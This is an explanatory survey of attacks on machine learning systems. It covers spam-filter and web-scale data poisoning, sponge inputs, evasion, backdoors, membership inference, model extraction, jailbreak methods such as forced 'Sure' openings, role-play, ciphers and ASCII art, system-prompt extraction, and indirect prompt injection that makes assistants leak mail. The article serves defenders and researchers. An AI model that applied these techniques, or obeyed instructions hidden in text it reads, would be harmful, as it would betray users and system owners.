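# What attackers want from machine learning systems: sabotaging rivals, lowering accuracy and controlling outputs

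## How does an attacker get at a machine learning system?

A machine learning system is a program whose rules are produced by a procedure that programmers write to find patterns in examples. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks, since anyone who can change the examples can change the program. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Early work, in the 2000s, dealt mostly with spam filters and other security software. The field now also covers the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from text gathered across the web. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to mid-2024.

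### A spam filter as example

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked it. Its training data is a collection of old emails. Each email carries a label, either "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). From these the filter computes a score for every word:

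$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{share of spam containing } w}{\text{share of spam containing } w + \text{share of ham containing } w}$$

A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 8% of ham scores 0.2. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new email into one number between 0 and 1. The email counts as ham if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. The word scores and the rule for combining them are the trained model. A modern neural network has millions or billions of numerical parameters instead of word scores, and it also gets them from its training data.

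The filter's developer tests it on labelled emails held back from training, called the test set. The share of these emails that the filter classifies correctly is its test accuracy. A false positive is a harmless email that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is spam that it lets through. A filter that misclassifies 50 out of 1,000 emails is 95% accurate whichever kind of error it makes, but false positives are worse for users because people rarely look in the spam folder and so miss real mail.

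Spam changes, so organisations retrain their filters, perhaps every week, on the mail they have received. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" occurs in 20 of the spam and 80 of the legitimate emails. An attacker sends 100 junk emails containing "invoice". They are correctly labelled as spam and added to the training set, and the next retraining raises the word's spam score from 0.2 to 0.58. If the attacker does this with every word in the dictionary, the filter starts to classify legitimate mail as spam. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, about 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 degraded the filter so much that most users would have had no reason to keep it. However, the emails were so long that about 200 of them contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, which an alert administrator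 might notice.

### Who can interfere, and at what stage

An attacker can interfere before training starts, while the developer is gathering data. Poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may add examples, alter existing ones or falsify labels. Anyone who can send email can put a message into a spam filter's training set, and website owners, encyclopedia editors and people who comment on articles may contribute text to a language model's. Vassilev and colleagues cite an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, in which someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to make detectors misclassify it.

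The people with access during training are mostly insiders, namely engineers who can edit the code, the labels or the model's parameters. Suppliers of software libraries also have some access. One attack in the NIST taxonomy tampers with the random numbers used in training to lower accuracy on chosen categories. Several parties can also train a model together through federated learning, in which each trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server, which merges them. A dishonest party can send updates that damage the merged model, though lowering its overall accuracy usually requires control of a large share of the participants.

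Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training that adapts a general model to a task or to people's preferences. The people who write or rate sample answers for fine-tuning can poison that data. The general model often comes from another company, which could have planted a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose).

Some systems keep learning from their users after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day, after users had poisoned it. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported masses of spam as "not spam".

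Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. A developer may use distillation to copy a rival's product, but the rival controls the teacher's answers, so it can spoil the student's training data.

Once a model is in use, ordinary customers can attack it without touching its training. In an evasion attack, they alter an input so that the model gets it wrong. Spammers do this by adding "good words", which are common in legitimate mail, to their messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) reports a test on a simple spam filter in which adding one good word to each spam message cut accuracy from 89% to 76% and raised the share of missed spam from 19% to 50%.

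Extraction means sending a model queries and using the answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. It is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker with a copy can practise evasion on it in private.

Chatbots give attackers another way in, because many fetch web pages or documents while composing an answer. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the fetched text through the same channel. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the model reads, and the model then follows them. Anyone who publishes a page that the chatbot fetches can try this, and the person harmed may be a user who asked an innocent question. Users can also type such instructions themselves, for example to get round a ban on dangerous answers.

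### What the attacker knows

An attacker's access ranges from white-box, which means knowing the whole system, including its training data and the model's design, to black-box, which means being able at most to send inputs and read the outputs. Researchers run white-box experiments largely to test a system against the strongest possible attacker, so the success rates they report may be well above what an outsider would achieve.

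Outsiders can still make up for what they do not know. Spammers can guess which words a filter counts as signs of legitimate mail, or learn them by probing the filter. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) recounts that Lowd and Meek, who devised the good-word attack, already thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer could inspect the filter. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on image classifiers and similar models typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint this way.

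In a poisoning attack, knowing more about the victim mainly reduces how much the attacker has to send. An attacker who knows only that the victim reads English can send a whole dictionary, which had 98,568 words in Nelson and colleagues' version. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings found in real mail. An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words and does not need to know its exact text. In an attack that sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

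Real attackers may not need much sophistication. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, such as fake login pages, that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Analysts found 100 deliberate evasions among them. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the evasions required the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

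### Reaching training data from outside

Poisoning is harder to arrange than evasion because the attacker has to get material into somebody else's training set. This was easy with Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, which kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Most research on models trained on a fixed dataset assumed that the attacker could alter some of the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an outsider could do so.

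The first attack Carlini and colleagues describe uses expired domains. LAION-400M, a widely used dataset for image models, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, with a caption for each. The images stay on other people's websites, and every developer who wants the dataset has to download them from there. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's curator saw one image and later downloaders get another. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets they examined for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

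The attack works only if people still download these datasets, so the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every image request with "not found", and logged who made the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested, on their own machines, whether poisoning so little data would affect a model. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a variant of the test, a safety filter flagged a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. Both tests aimed to cause specific errors on chosen pictures and did not try to make the model worse in general.

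The other route is to edit Wikipedia shortly before it is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep any vandalism present when a page is copied. For the English edition, copying began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could use one snapshot to predict when an article would be copied for the next. These predictions were mostly right to within half an hour, and about a third of reverted edits had stood for more than an hour. From this, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

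The researchers give no price for the Wikipedia attack. Editing is free, but the attacker needs accounts, automation and effort. The 6.5% is in practice an upper estimate, since the calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses, and the researchers made no edits to test it. An attacker with modest aims would need far less than 6.5%.

Nobody seems to have used the domain trick at the time. The researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and were serving different images, and found only one, which belonged to a domain speculator showing advertisements. Six datasets have since published digital fingerprints of their images so that downloaders can discard any that have changed. Concern has continued since this fix. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from US security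 agencies and foreign partners, and CADE's summary of the guidance, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, lists expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits among its warnings.

Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a current language model's training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the rest of the web, particularly comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Together, these figures give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Earlier work had put the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor at about 250, so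 an attacker would have to try some 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. Advertisements did not work, because their text never appears in the version of the page that the crawler saves.

The estimate is based on one developer's filters, not on live attempts, and websites' defences against bots could lower it. Even if an attacker gets text into the training data, later training may remove most of its effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text in which 0.1% of the material favoured one brand over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, their largest model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

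### Motive, technical goal and method

The motive is what the attacker hopes to gain, such as profit, a successful protest or an advantage in war. The technical goal is the failure the attacker wants to cause in the model. NIST sorts these into failures of availability, integrity, privacy and permitted use. The method is how the attacker causes that failure, for example by poisoning or evasion.

Attacks on the spam filter studied by Nelson and colleagues show that one method can serve different goals, and that one goal can be reached by different methods. A spammer can poison the filter's training data with emails containing a whole dictionary, so that it hides a great deal of real mail and the victim switches it off. A contractor can poison the data with emails containing the names of competing firms, so that their bids for a job never arrive. Both want money, but the spammer needs the filter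 to fail in general, while the contractor needs it to keep working on everything except the rivals' messages. The spammer could also get past the filter without poisoning it, by adding words to the spam that are common in legitimate mail.

Attackers with different motives can use the same method. Bursztein found people abusing user feedback to take down competitors and to take revenge. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down the CNN app's rating in the app stores. Attackers can also plant web comments for different reasons. Graf and colleagues consider one attacker who wants a future model to recommend a product or repeat a political claim, and another who wants the model to answer questions on some subject with nonsense.

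## What goals do attackers have, and which attacks serve each?

### From two goals to four

Researchers first sorted attacks on learning systems by goal when many of those systems were security filters, which let some traffic through and blocked the rest. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used the example of an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network and labels each event "normal" or "intrusion". The paper classified attacks on the detector by influence, security violation and specificity.

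Influence describes whether an attack affects training. A causative attack, such as poisoning, changes the data the system learns from, while an exploratory attack, such as evasion, probes or exploits the finished model. The security violation is the kind of failure the attack causes. An integrity attack makes the detector pass an intrusion as normal, and an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes "effectively unusable". Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, on one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed with any error of the kind the attacker wants.

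Two options for each property give eight classes of attack, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message with the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the filter counts single words and learns from the harmless message, it may later let the sales pitch through. Swapping typical spam words for synonyms is an exploratory attack, because it gets past the filter without affecting its training. The dictionary emails of Nelson and colleagues are a causative availability attack.

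Exploratory availability attacks were harder to illustrate. In the 2010 paper's example, a spammer sends out a mass of spam with the victim's address as the sender. Bounced messages, holiday replies and complaints then bury the victim's real mail, although the filter has made no mistake. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class on the learning part of a system, and suspected that attackers who cannot influence training have easier ways to cause an outage. They did suggest that an attacker could delay mail by sending many pictures, because some spam filters analysed pictures, which took much longer than analysing text.

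The 2010 paper also linked each goal to a type of error. Integrity attacks produced false negatives, and availability attacks usually produced false positives. This distinction works for a filter with two possible outputs, the only case the paper analysed, but not for a model that sorts photographs into a thousand categories or writes text.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy attacks, which use a model's responses to infer confidential information used to train it. They noted that the 2006 scheme had no category for these attacks.

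In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive AI, which classifies inputs or predicts numbers, separately from attacks on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Three attacker goals appear in both schemes. An availability attack disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system. An integrity attack makes the system work against its purpose and produce outputs the attacker wants. A privacy attack leaks restricted information, which may be about people in the training data or about the model itself.

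The generative scheme has a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the technical restrictions an owner places on a system, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with weapons. A chatbot has many more abilities that its owner needs to restrict than a spam filter does. The attacker is usually a user of the system who gets a useful answer, so the victim is the owner or a third party. NIST's index also lists supply-chain attacks alongside the goals, although that term describes how the attacker gets in.

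The older papers treat an integrity violation as letting something harmful through, but the NIST scheme broadens the term to cover any output the attacker has chosen. For example, a contractor might poison a spam filter so that rivals' bids never arrive. Blocking a legitimate email is a false positive, so this is a targeted availability attack in the 2010 scheme, whereas NIST classifies it as targeted poisoning, a type of integrity violation.

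### Why a less accurate model counts as unavailable

NIST classifies indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack, along with attacks that slow a service down, even though a poisoned model still answers every request, usually at its normal speed.

Attacks that lower accuracy are called availability attacks partly for historical reasons. A spam filter that blocks real mail denies people their mail, much as a broken mail server would. Barreno and colleagues suggested that an attacker might cause constant false alarms in an intrusion detector to force its administrator to switch it off. NIST's definition of availability includes "reliable" access, which a service that is often wrong does not provide.

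The term "availability attack" fits an attack that ruins a model better than one that makes it slightly worse. Suppose poisoning lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 92%, so that errors rise by 60%, from 50 to 80 per 1,000 answers. Few people would call this model unavailable, but its maker could lose customers to a rival because of the extra errors.

Grouping outages with accuracy loss also hides a difference in how easily operators notice them. An operator learns of an outage almost at once, but a monitor that checks only whether the service responds will not detect a loss of accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues say that availability poisoning is usually detectable from ordinary performance measures because it causes a large drop in performance. This is true only when the drop is large and the developer's test data is sound. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that users who notice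 failures may abandon a system, and that the risks can be greater if they do not notice.

The NIST taxonomy also blurs the boundary between availability and integrity attacks. One of its examples of availability poisoning involves detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators retrain on recent sensor readings because equipment drifts with age. An attacker can imitate a faulty sensor during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. In the older schemes, a missed attack is the standard example of an integrity violation.

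### Availability: making answers wrong or slow

The dictionary emails ruined SpamBayes while making up only about 1% of its training data, but other models can be much harder to damage. The simplest general method is label flipping, in which the attacker adds examples with wrong labels, but these may have to make up a large share of the training data. An attacker who knows the model and its data can instead calculate which examples would raise its error most. Without that knowledge, an attacker can do the calculation on a substitute model and hope that the examples damage the real one too.

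Some attackers want to make a model slower and more expensive to run, rather than less accurate. They use sponge inputs, which make the model do as much computation as possible while leaving its answer unchanged. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, a 2026 paper on sponge attacks, reports that the researchers who introduced the idea in 2020 raised language models' energy use and response time about 30-fold when they had full access to the models. The paper also reports that they attacked a commercial translation service from outside, and a single input increased its response time from about a thousandth of a second to several seconds.

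On image models, the attack keeps chips from saving energy. Many of a neural network's internal values are zero while it processes a picture, and some chips save energy by skipping them. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains how a sponge picture makes more of these values non-zero, leaving the chip less to skip. An attacker who knows the model can calculate such a picture directly, while one who doesn't can use a genetic algorithm, which starts from random pictures and repeatedly breeds new ones from those that use the most energy.

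That search can take outsiders prohibitively long, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a review of the field. The attacker has to wait for the target's response to each candidate, and the target gets slower as the candidates improve. However, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* derived simpler attacks from a study of how uniform surfaces in a picture affect the network, and these worked about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

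An attacker can also make the model itself waste energy. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) interfered with training so that the finished model used more energy on every input, including those from honest users. They needed to control only a few model updates, which a dishonest participant in federated learning or a company hired to train the model might be able to do. In their experiments, the attack almost completely cancelled the benefit of specialised chips. Removing the effect from a trained model may be too expensive for most users. Accuracy tests are poorly suited to detecting such an attack because the harm is higher electricity bills and longer waits.

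### Integrity: making the model give a chosen wrong answer

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a small change to an input that produces a large change in the answer. For a picture $x$, a model $f$ and a wrong answer $t$ that the attacker has chosen, one common version of the problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ measures its size. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the answer and adjust the pixels accordingly, often so slightly that people see no difference. In an untargeted version, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. Some changes are universal, meaning the same pattern causes errors on most pictures, and it often works on networks with different designs. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack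 on speech recognisers, which alters a recording almost inaudibly so that it is transcribed as any text the attacker likes.

Changes to a physical object can still fool a model when the object is photographed. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that make a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. They have also put black and white stickers on road signs to make a model misread the signs.

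Criminals have used cruder means, such as wearing masks, making deepfakes or holding up pictures of other people. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 such attempts to fool its face checks, which US state agencies used for benefit claims. The figure counts only the attempts that the company caught, so it doesn't measure how often such attempts succeed. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had got past the checks, using wigs to have fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, put the losses from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system at more than $77 million.

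In targeted poisoning, the attacker arranges during training for the model to get one particular input wrong, and does not need to alter that input later. Carlini and colleagues' experiment with replaced web images was an attack of this kind, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts. Other attacks aim at whole groups of inputs, such as all records that share certain features. Vassilev and colleagues class these as targeted, though the model may be practically useless for members of the group.

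To use a backdoor, an attacker plants a behaviour during training and later shows the model the trigger that sets it off. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The model learned to give the false label to anything with the patch on it. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The two important measurements are how often the trigger works and how accurate the model remains without it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both to be high.

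### Privacy: learning what the model or its owner knows

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This matters when membership is itself secret, as in a study of people with a rare disease. The simplest attack works because training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from. The attacker feeds the model a record with its correct label, measures the error, and guesses "member" if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on the training data.

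Some records are easy to predict and give a low error even when the model was not trained on them. In a stronger attack, the attacker therefore trains extra models, called shadow models, some with the record and some without. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from the models trained on the record and another to the scores from the rest, then checks which curve makes the real model's score more likely.

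Average accuracy is a poor measure of success here. Suppose an attacker faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, correctly names 10 members, and calls everyone else a non-member. The attacker is right in 1,010 of 2,000 cases, or 50.5%, which is barely better than chance, yet has exposed 10 people with no false positives. Researchers therefore measure how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, simple error thresholds perform similarly by that standard to an older, computationally intensive method that trains thousands of shadow models.

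There is a mathematical limit on this attack if the developer uses differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to training so that no single record affects the result much. In its basic form, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, it guarantees

$$\text{share of members found} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{share of non-members falsely accused}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. Large values of $\varepsilon$ are common because smaller ones require more randomness, which lowers accuracy. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ more than 300 million. At that size, the inequality alone puts no useful limit on attacks, although actual attacks may be far less successful than it allows.

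An attacker can sometimes get confidential information from a chatbot by asking for it. Companies steer their chatbots with a system prompt, hidden instructions that they may regard as a trade secret. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a few fixed requests, such as one to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Researchers have also got some models to reveal personal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong people.

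Model extraction targets the model itself. For a simple model this can be plain algebra. Logistic regression gives each input a probability $p$ that follows the rule

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

If the service reports $p$ exactly, each query gives the attacker one equation for the $d+1$ unknowns $w_1,\dots,w_d$ and $b$. An attacker can therefore recover all the parameters of a model with 100 input features from 101 well-chosen queries. For large neural networks, exact extraction is impossible in general, and even finding a model that behaves identically is computationally intractable in the worst case. But a model that performs similarly can be enough for an attacker, which is why AI companies worry about competitors distilling their models. Researchers have also used ordinary queries to recover one layer of commercial language models, up to certain symmetries.

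### Misuse, and instructions hidden in text

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse dangerous requests. For example, an attacker may instruct the model to begin its reply with "Sure", to avoid words of refusal, or to play a character without scruples. Other jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training. A model may be able to process a request in Morse code, a simple cipher or a less common language, even though its refusal training covered mostly plain English.

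Attackers can automate the search for jailbreak prompts. One method adjusts a string of characters until the target model starts to comply. Such strings sometimes work on other models, so an attacker can develop them on a model with public parameters and try them against a closed one. In another method, one language model writes the prompts and a second judges whether the target's answers are harmful. Someone who can retrain a model may remove its refusals directly, without a jailbreak prompt.

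Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's success as the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. Vassilev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that leading models remained highly vulnerable, but gave no overall rate. They also warned that results are often not comparable, because papers make different assumptions. A jailbreak's success rate depends on which requests are tested, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as a harmful answer.

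Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking when users type the instructions themselves. When a third party hides them in a web page or document, NIST calls the attack indirect and classifies it under the other three goals. The attacker can harm availability by instructing the model to carry out a long task before answering, or to begin each sentence with a marker that ends the text, so the user gets an empty reply. Hidden instructions can also harm integrity by making the model give a false summary, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent product, and privacy by making an email assistant forward messages to the attacker. Researchers have demonstrated all of these attacks, mostly as proofs of concept.

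### How the attacks compare

An attack that changes few answers is usually harder to notice than one that changes many. Someone who tests only accuracy will also miss attacks that raise the system's running costs or expose secret information.

| Goal | Attack | Stage | Access needed | Measure of success | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Indiscriminate poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, or many participants in federated learning | Fall in accuracy on clean test data | The developer, if the fall is large; users, through more errors |
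| Availability | Sponge input | Use | Queries; knowledge of the model helps | Extra energy or time per answer | The operator, from delays and bills |
| Availability | Sponge poisoning | Training | Part of the training process | Extra energy across all inputs | An operator who compares costs with a clean model |
| Integrity | Evasion | Use | Control of the input; queries or a substitute model help | Share of altered inputs with the wrong answer | Often only the victim, after the harm |
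| Integrity | Targeted poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Whether the chosen input gets the chosen answer | Probably nobody, until that input matters |
| Integrity | Backdoor | Training and use | Part of the training data or the model, plus the later input | How often the trigger works, and accuracy without it | Probably nobody, until someone uses the trigger |
| Privacy | Membership inference | Use | Queries and a record to check | Members found at a low false positive rate | Probably nobody, since the queries can look normal |
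| Privacy | Model extraction | Use | Queries, often many | How closely the copy matches the original | An operator who watches for unusual queries |
| Misuse | Jailbreak | Use | A user account | Share of forbidden requests answered | An operator who reviews conversations |
| Availability, integrity or privacy | Indirect prompt injection | Use | A page or document that the model reads | How often the model obeys | The user, if the effect is visible |

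### One method, several goals

The table puts attacks in separate rows, but they overlap in practice. Poisoning, for example, can serve all four goals. It can ruin an email filter or change how the filter classifies one email. It can also help with property inference, a privacy attack in which an attacker tries to learn what share of the training data has some sensitive feature. Adding examples with that feature can make the share easier to infer from the trained model. For misuse, an attacker can poison the data that teaches a chatbot what people prefer, and plant a phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak.

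Evasion can also serve misuse. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbot refuses when the word is written in plain English but answers when it is drawn.

Reaching one goal can also help an attacker reach another, as when an attacker copies a model to practise evasion on the copy. Membership inference helps attackers extract training data. The attacker has a language model generate a large amount of text, then uses membership inference to pick out the passages the model has memorised.

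In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang and colleagues describe poisoning one system to prepare an attack on another. The poisoned system is a detector that learns how traffic normally varies across a large network and raises an alarm when it sees something else. The attacker wants to flood one route without setting off the alarm, so they send extra junk traffic along that route during training. The detector then learns to treat big swings there as normal. Increasing the junk by 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took much longer but were harder to spot. The paper says the poisoning violates the detector's integrity, but its purpose is to make the network unavailable.

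The spammer in the dictionary attack instead uses an availability attack to get advertisements seen. An integrity attack that slipped a single advertisement past a working filter would have served the same goal.

### Harm to the victim in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE also maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS follows an attacker's progress through a victim's systems. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step, such as gaining access, avoiding detection or stealing data. Privacy attacks and jailbreaks are therefore spread over several tactics. A jailbreak, for instance, may help an attacker extract information, use tools that ordinary users cannot reach, or control a hijacked AI agent.

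Among MITRE's tactics, Impact is the closest to sabotage. It covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt, destroy or "erode confidence in" a victim's AI systems and data. MITRE adds that business processes may look fine even though an attacker has altered them, so Impact covers unnoticed damage more explicitly than NIST's availability goal does.

One technique under this tactic, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, has its own page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. The page describes attackers who degrade a model with adversarial inputs so that people gradually lose confidence in it. The victim wastes money trying to fix the model and more money doing the model's work by hand. MITRE uses "integrity" here for a general loss of performance, which NIST would classify under availability if it came from poisoning. Anyone comparing incident reports from the two schemes has to check what happened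 to the model, because the schemes can label the same attack differently.

MITRE also separates attacks that raise the victim's costs from attacks that interrupt service. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests, and inputs that require useless computation, meant to degrade a service or shut it down. D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting* covers attacks meant to run up the victim's bill. Many companies pay for each use of a rented AI model, and their systems may automatically rent more computers when demand rises. An attacker can exploit this with many simple queries or a few expensive ones, such as sponge inputs or requests for extremely long answers or complex reasoning. D3FEND's *Resource-Intensive Queries* warns that a few expensive queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood.

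Cost harvesting is meant to cause the victim a financial loss, whereas hijackers use the victim's computers for their own ends. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a hijacking case involving Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines. Over seven months, unknown attackers used a security hole in Ray to steal information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. One estimate put the cost of the machines and computing time at almost $1 billion. These attackers wanted the computing power and presumably didn't care whether the victims lost money.

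ATLAS also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", depending on how well established it is. It rates direct prompt injection "realized" and the indirect form only "demonstrated". The labels need some caution, because ATLAS rates phishing with deepfakes "feasible" even though MITRE's own entry cites reported frauds, including one that allegedly cost an engineering firm $25 million.

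### The missing motive

None of these schemes has a category for why someone attacks. The cost harvesting entry covers attackers who want the victim to lose money, but doesn't distinguish between competitors, extortionists and angry former employees. ATLAS also has a group of entries called External Harms, which lists financial, reputational and other damage to victims. Of these, only the entry on stolen intellectual property describes what the attacker gains, which is free use of a paid service.

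Researchers already knew that attackers' motives differ when they proposed the early schemes. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues mentioned a merchant who wants a security system to block traffic to a competitor's web shop. Huang and colleagues observed that the same attack on a spam filter could serve either a spammer or a business owner who wants a competitor to miss customers' orders. But these are only examples, and neither paper includes motive among the three properties in its scheme.

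The 2010 paper can represent this because it gives the attacker and the defender separate cost functions, which state how much each possible error harms or benefits them. To keep the explanation simple, the paper assumes that every loss to the defender brings the attacker a similar gain. Its argument does not depend on this assumption, but under it the cost functions no longer distinguish a rival from a vandal.

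A vandal and a competitor have different goals when some of the customers a product loses don't move to the competitor. Suppose a sabotaged product loses 100 customers, of whom 30 move to the competitor and 70 stop using such products. A vandal may count all 100 as a success. The competitor gains only 30, and may lose them again if the sabotage is discovered. It therefore has more reason than the vandal to hide the damage and to prefer errors that send customers its way. A spammer who attacks the same product instead needs failures so obvious that people turn it off.

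An attacker's motive can also be defensive. Vassilev and colleagues mention publicly available tools for poisoning images, built to help artists protect their copyright, and warn that people with malicious intent could use them too. Because the technical goal and method may be the same in both cases, a developer who finds such images in a training set can classify the attack correctly and still not know whether an artist or a competitor put them there.

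## How much can poisoned training data lower a model's accuracy?

The damage from indiscriminate poisoning depends on how far a small share of bad examples can outweigh the good ones. Theorists have calculated how much error an attacker can cause at a given poison rate, whatever the training method. Experimenters have measured the error that particular attacks cause in particular models, and their results range from below the theoretical figure to far above it.

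### The error that no learner can rule out

Kearns and Li established the basic limit in their 1993 paper *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, a learner receives labelled examples one at a time, and each comes from an attacker with probability $b$. The attacker knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

A spam filter can illustrate the proof. Suppose that invoices from one firm, all worded alike, make up a share $e$ of all mail. In world A these invoices are legitimate, and in world B they are spam. Everything else is the same in both worlds. In world A, the attacker spends the whole share $b$ on copies of the invoice labelled "spam". In world B, the attacker sends copies labelled "legitimate". The invoices then appear in the training data in these proportions:

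| | Labelled legitimate | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|
| World A | $(1-b)e$ | $b$ |
| World B | $b$ | $(1-b)e$ |

The two rows are identical when

$$b=(1-b)e, \quad\text{or}\quad e=\frac{b}{1-b}$$

At that point the training data looks the same in both worlds, so no learner can tell which world it comes from. However the filter classifies the invoices, it is wrong in one of the worlds and misclassifies a share $e$ of all mail there. Collecting more mail doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. A filter that guesses at random is right half the time, but its developer still can't guarantee an error below $e$. Kearns and Li's proof uses two disputed inputs, because they count errors on the two classes separately, but it gives the same limit.

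An attacker who controls 5% of the examples can therefore prevent any guarantee of an error below about 5.3%. With 10% the figure is 11.1%, and with 20% it is 25%. The fraction $b/(1-b)$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one, so it is easy to compare with results from experiments that use the same ratio.

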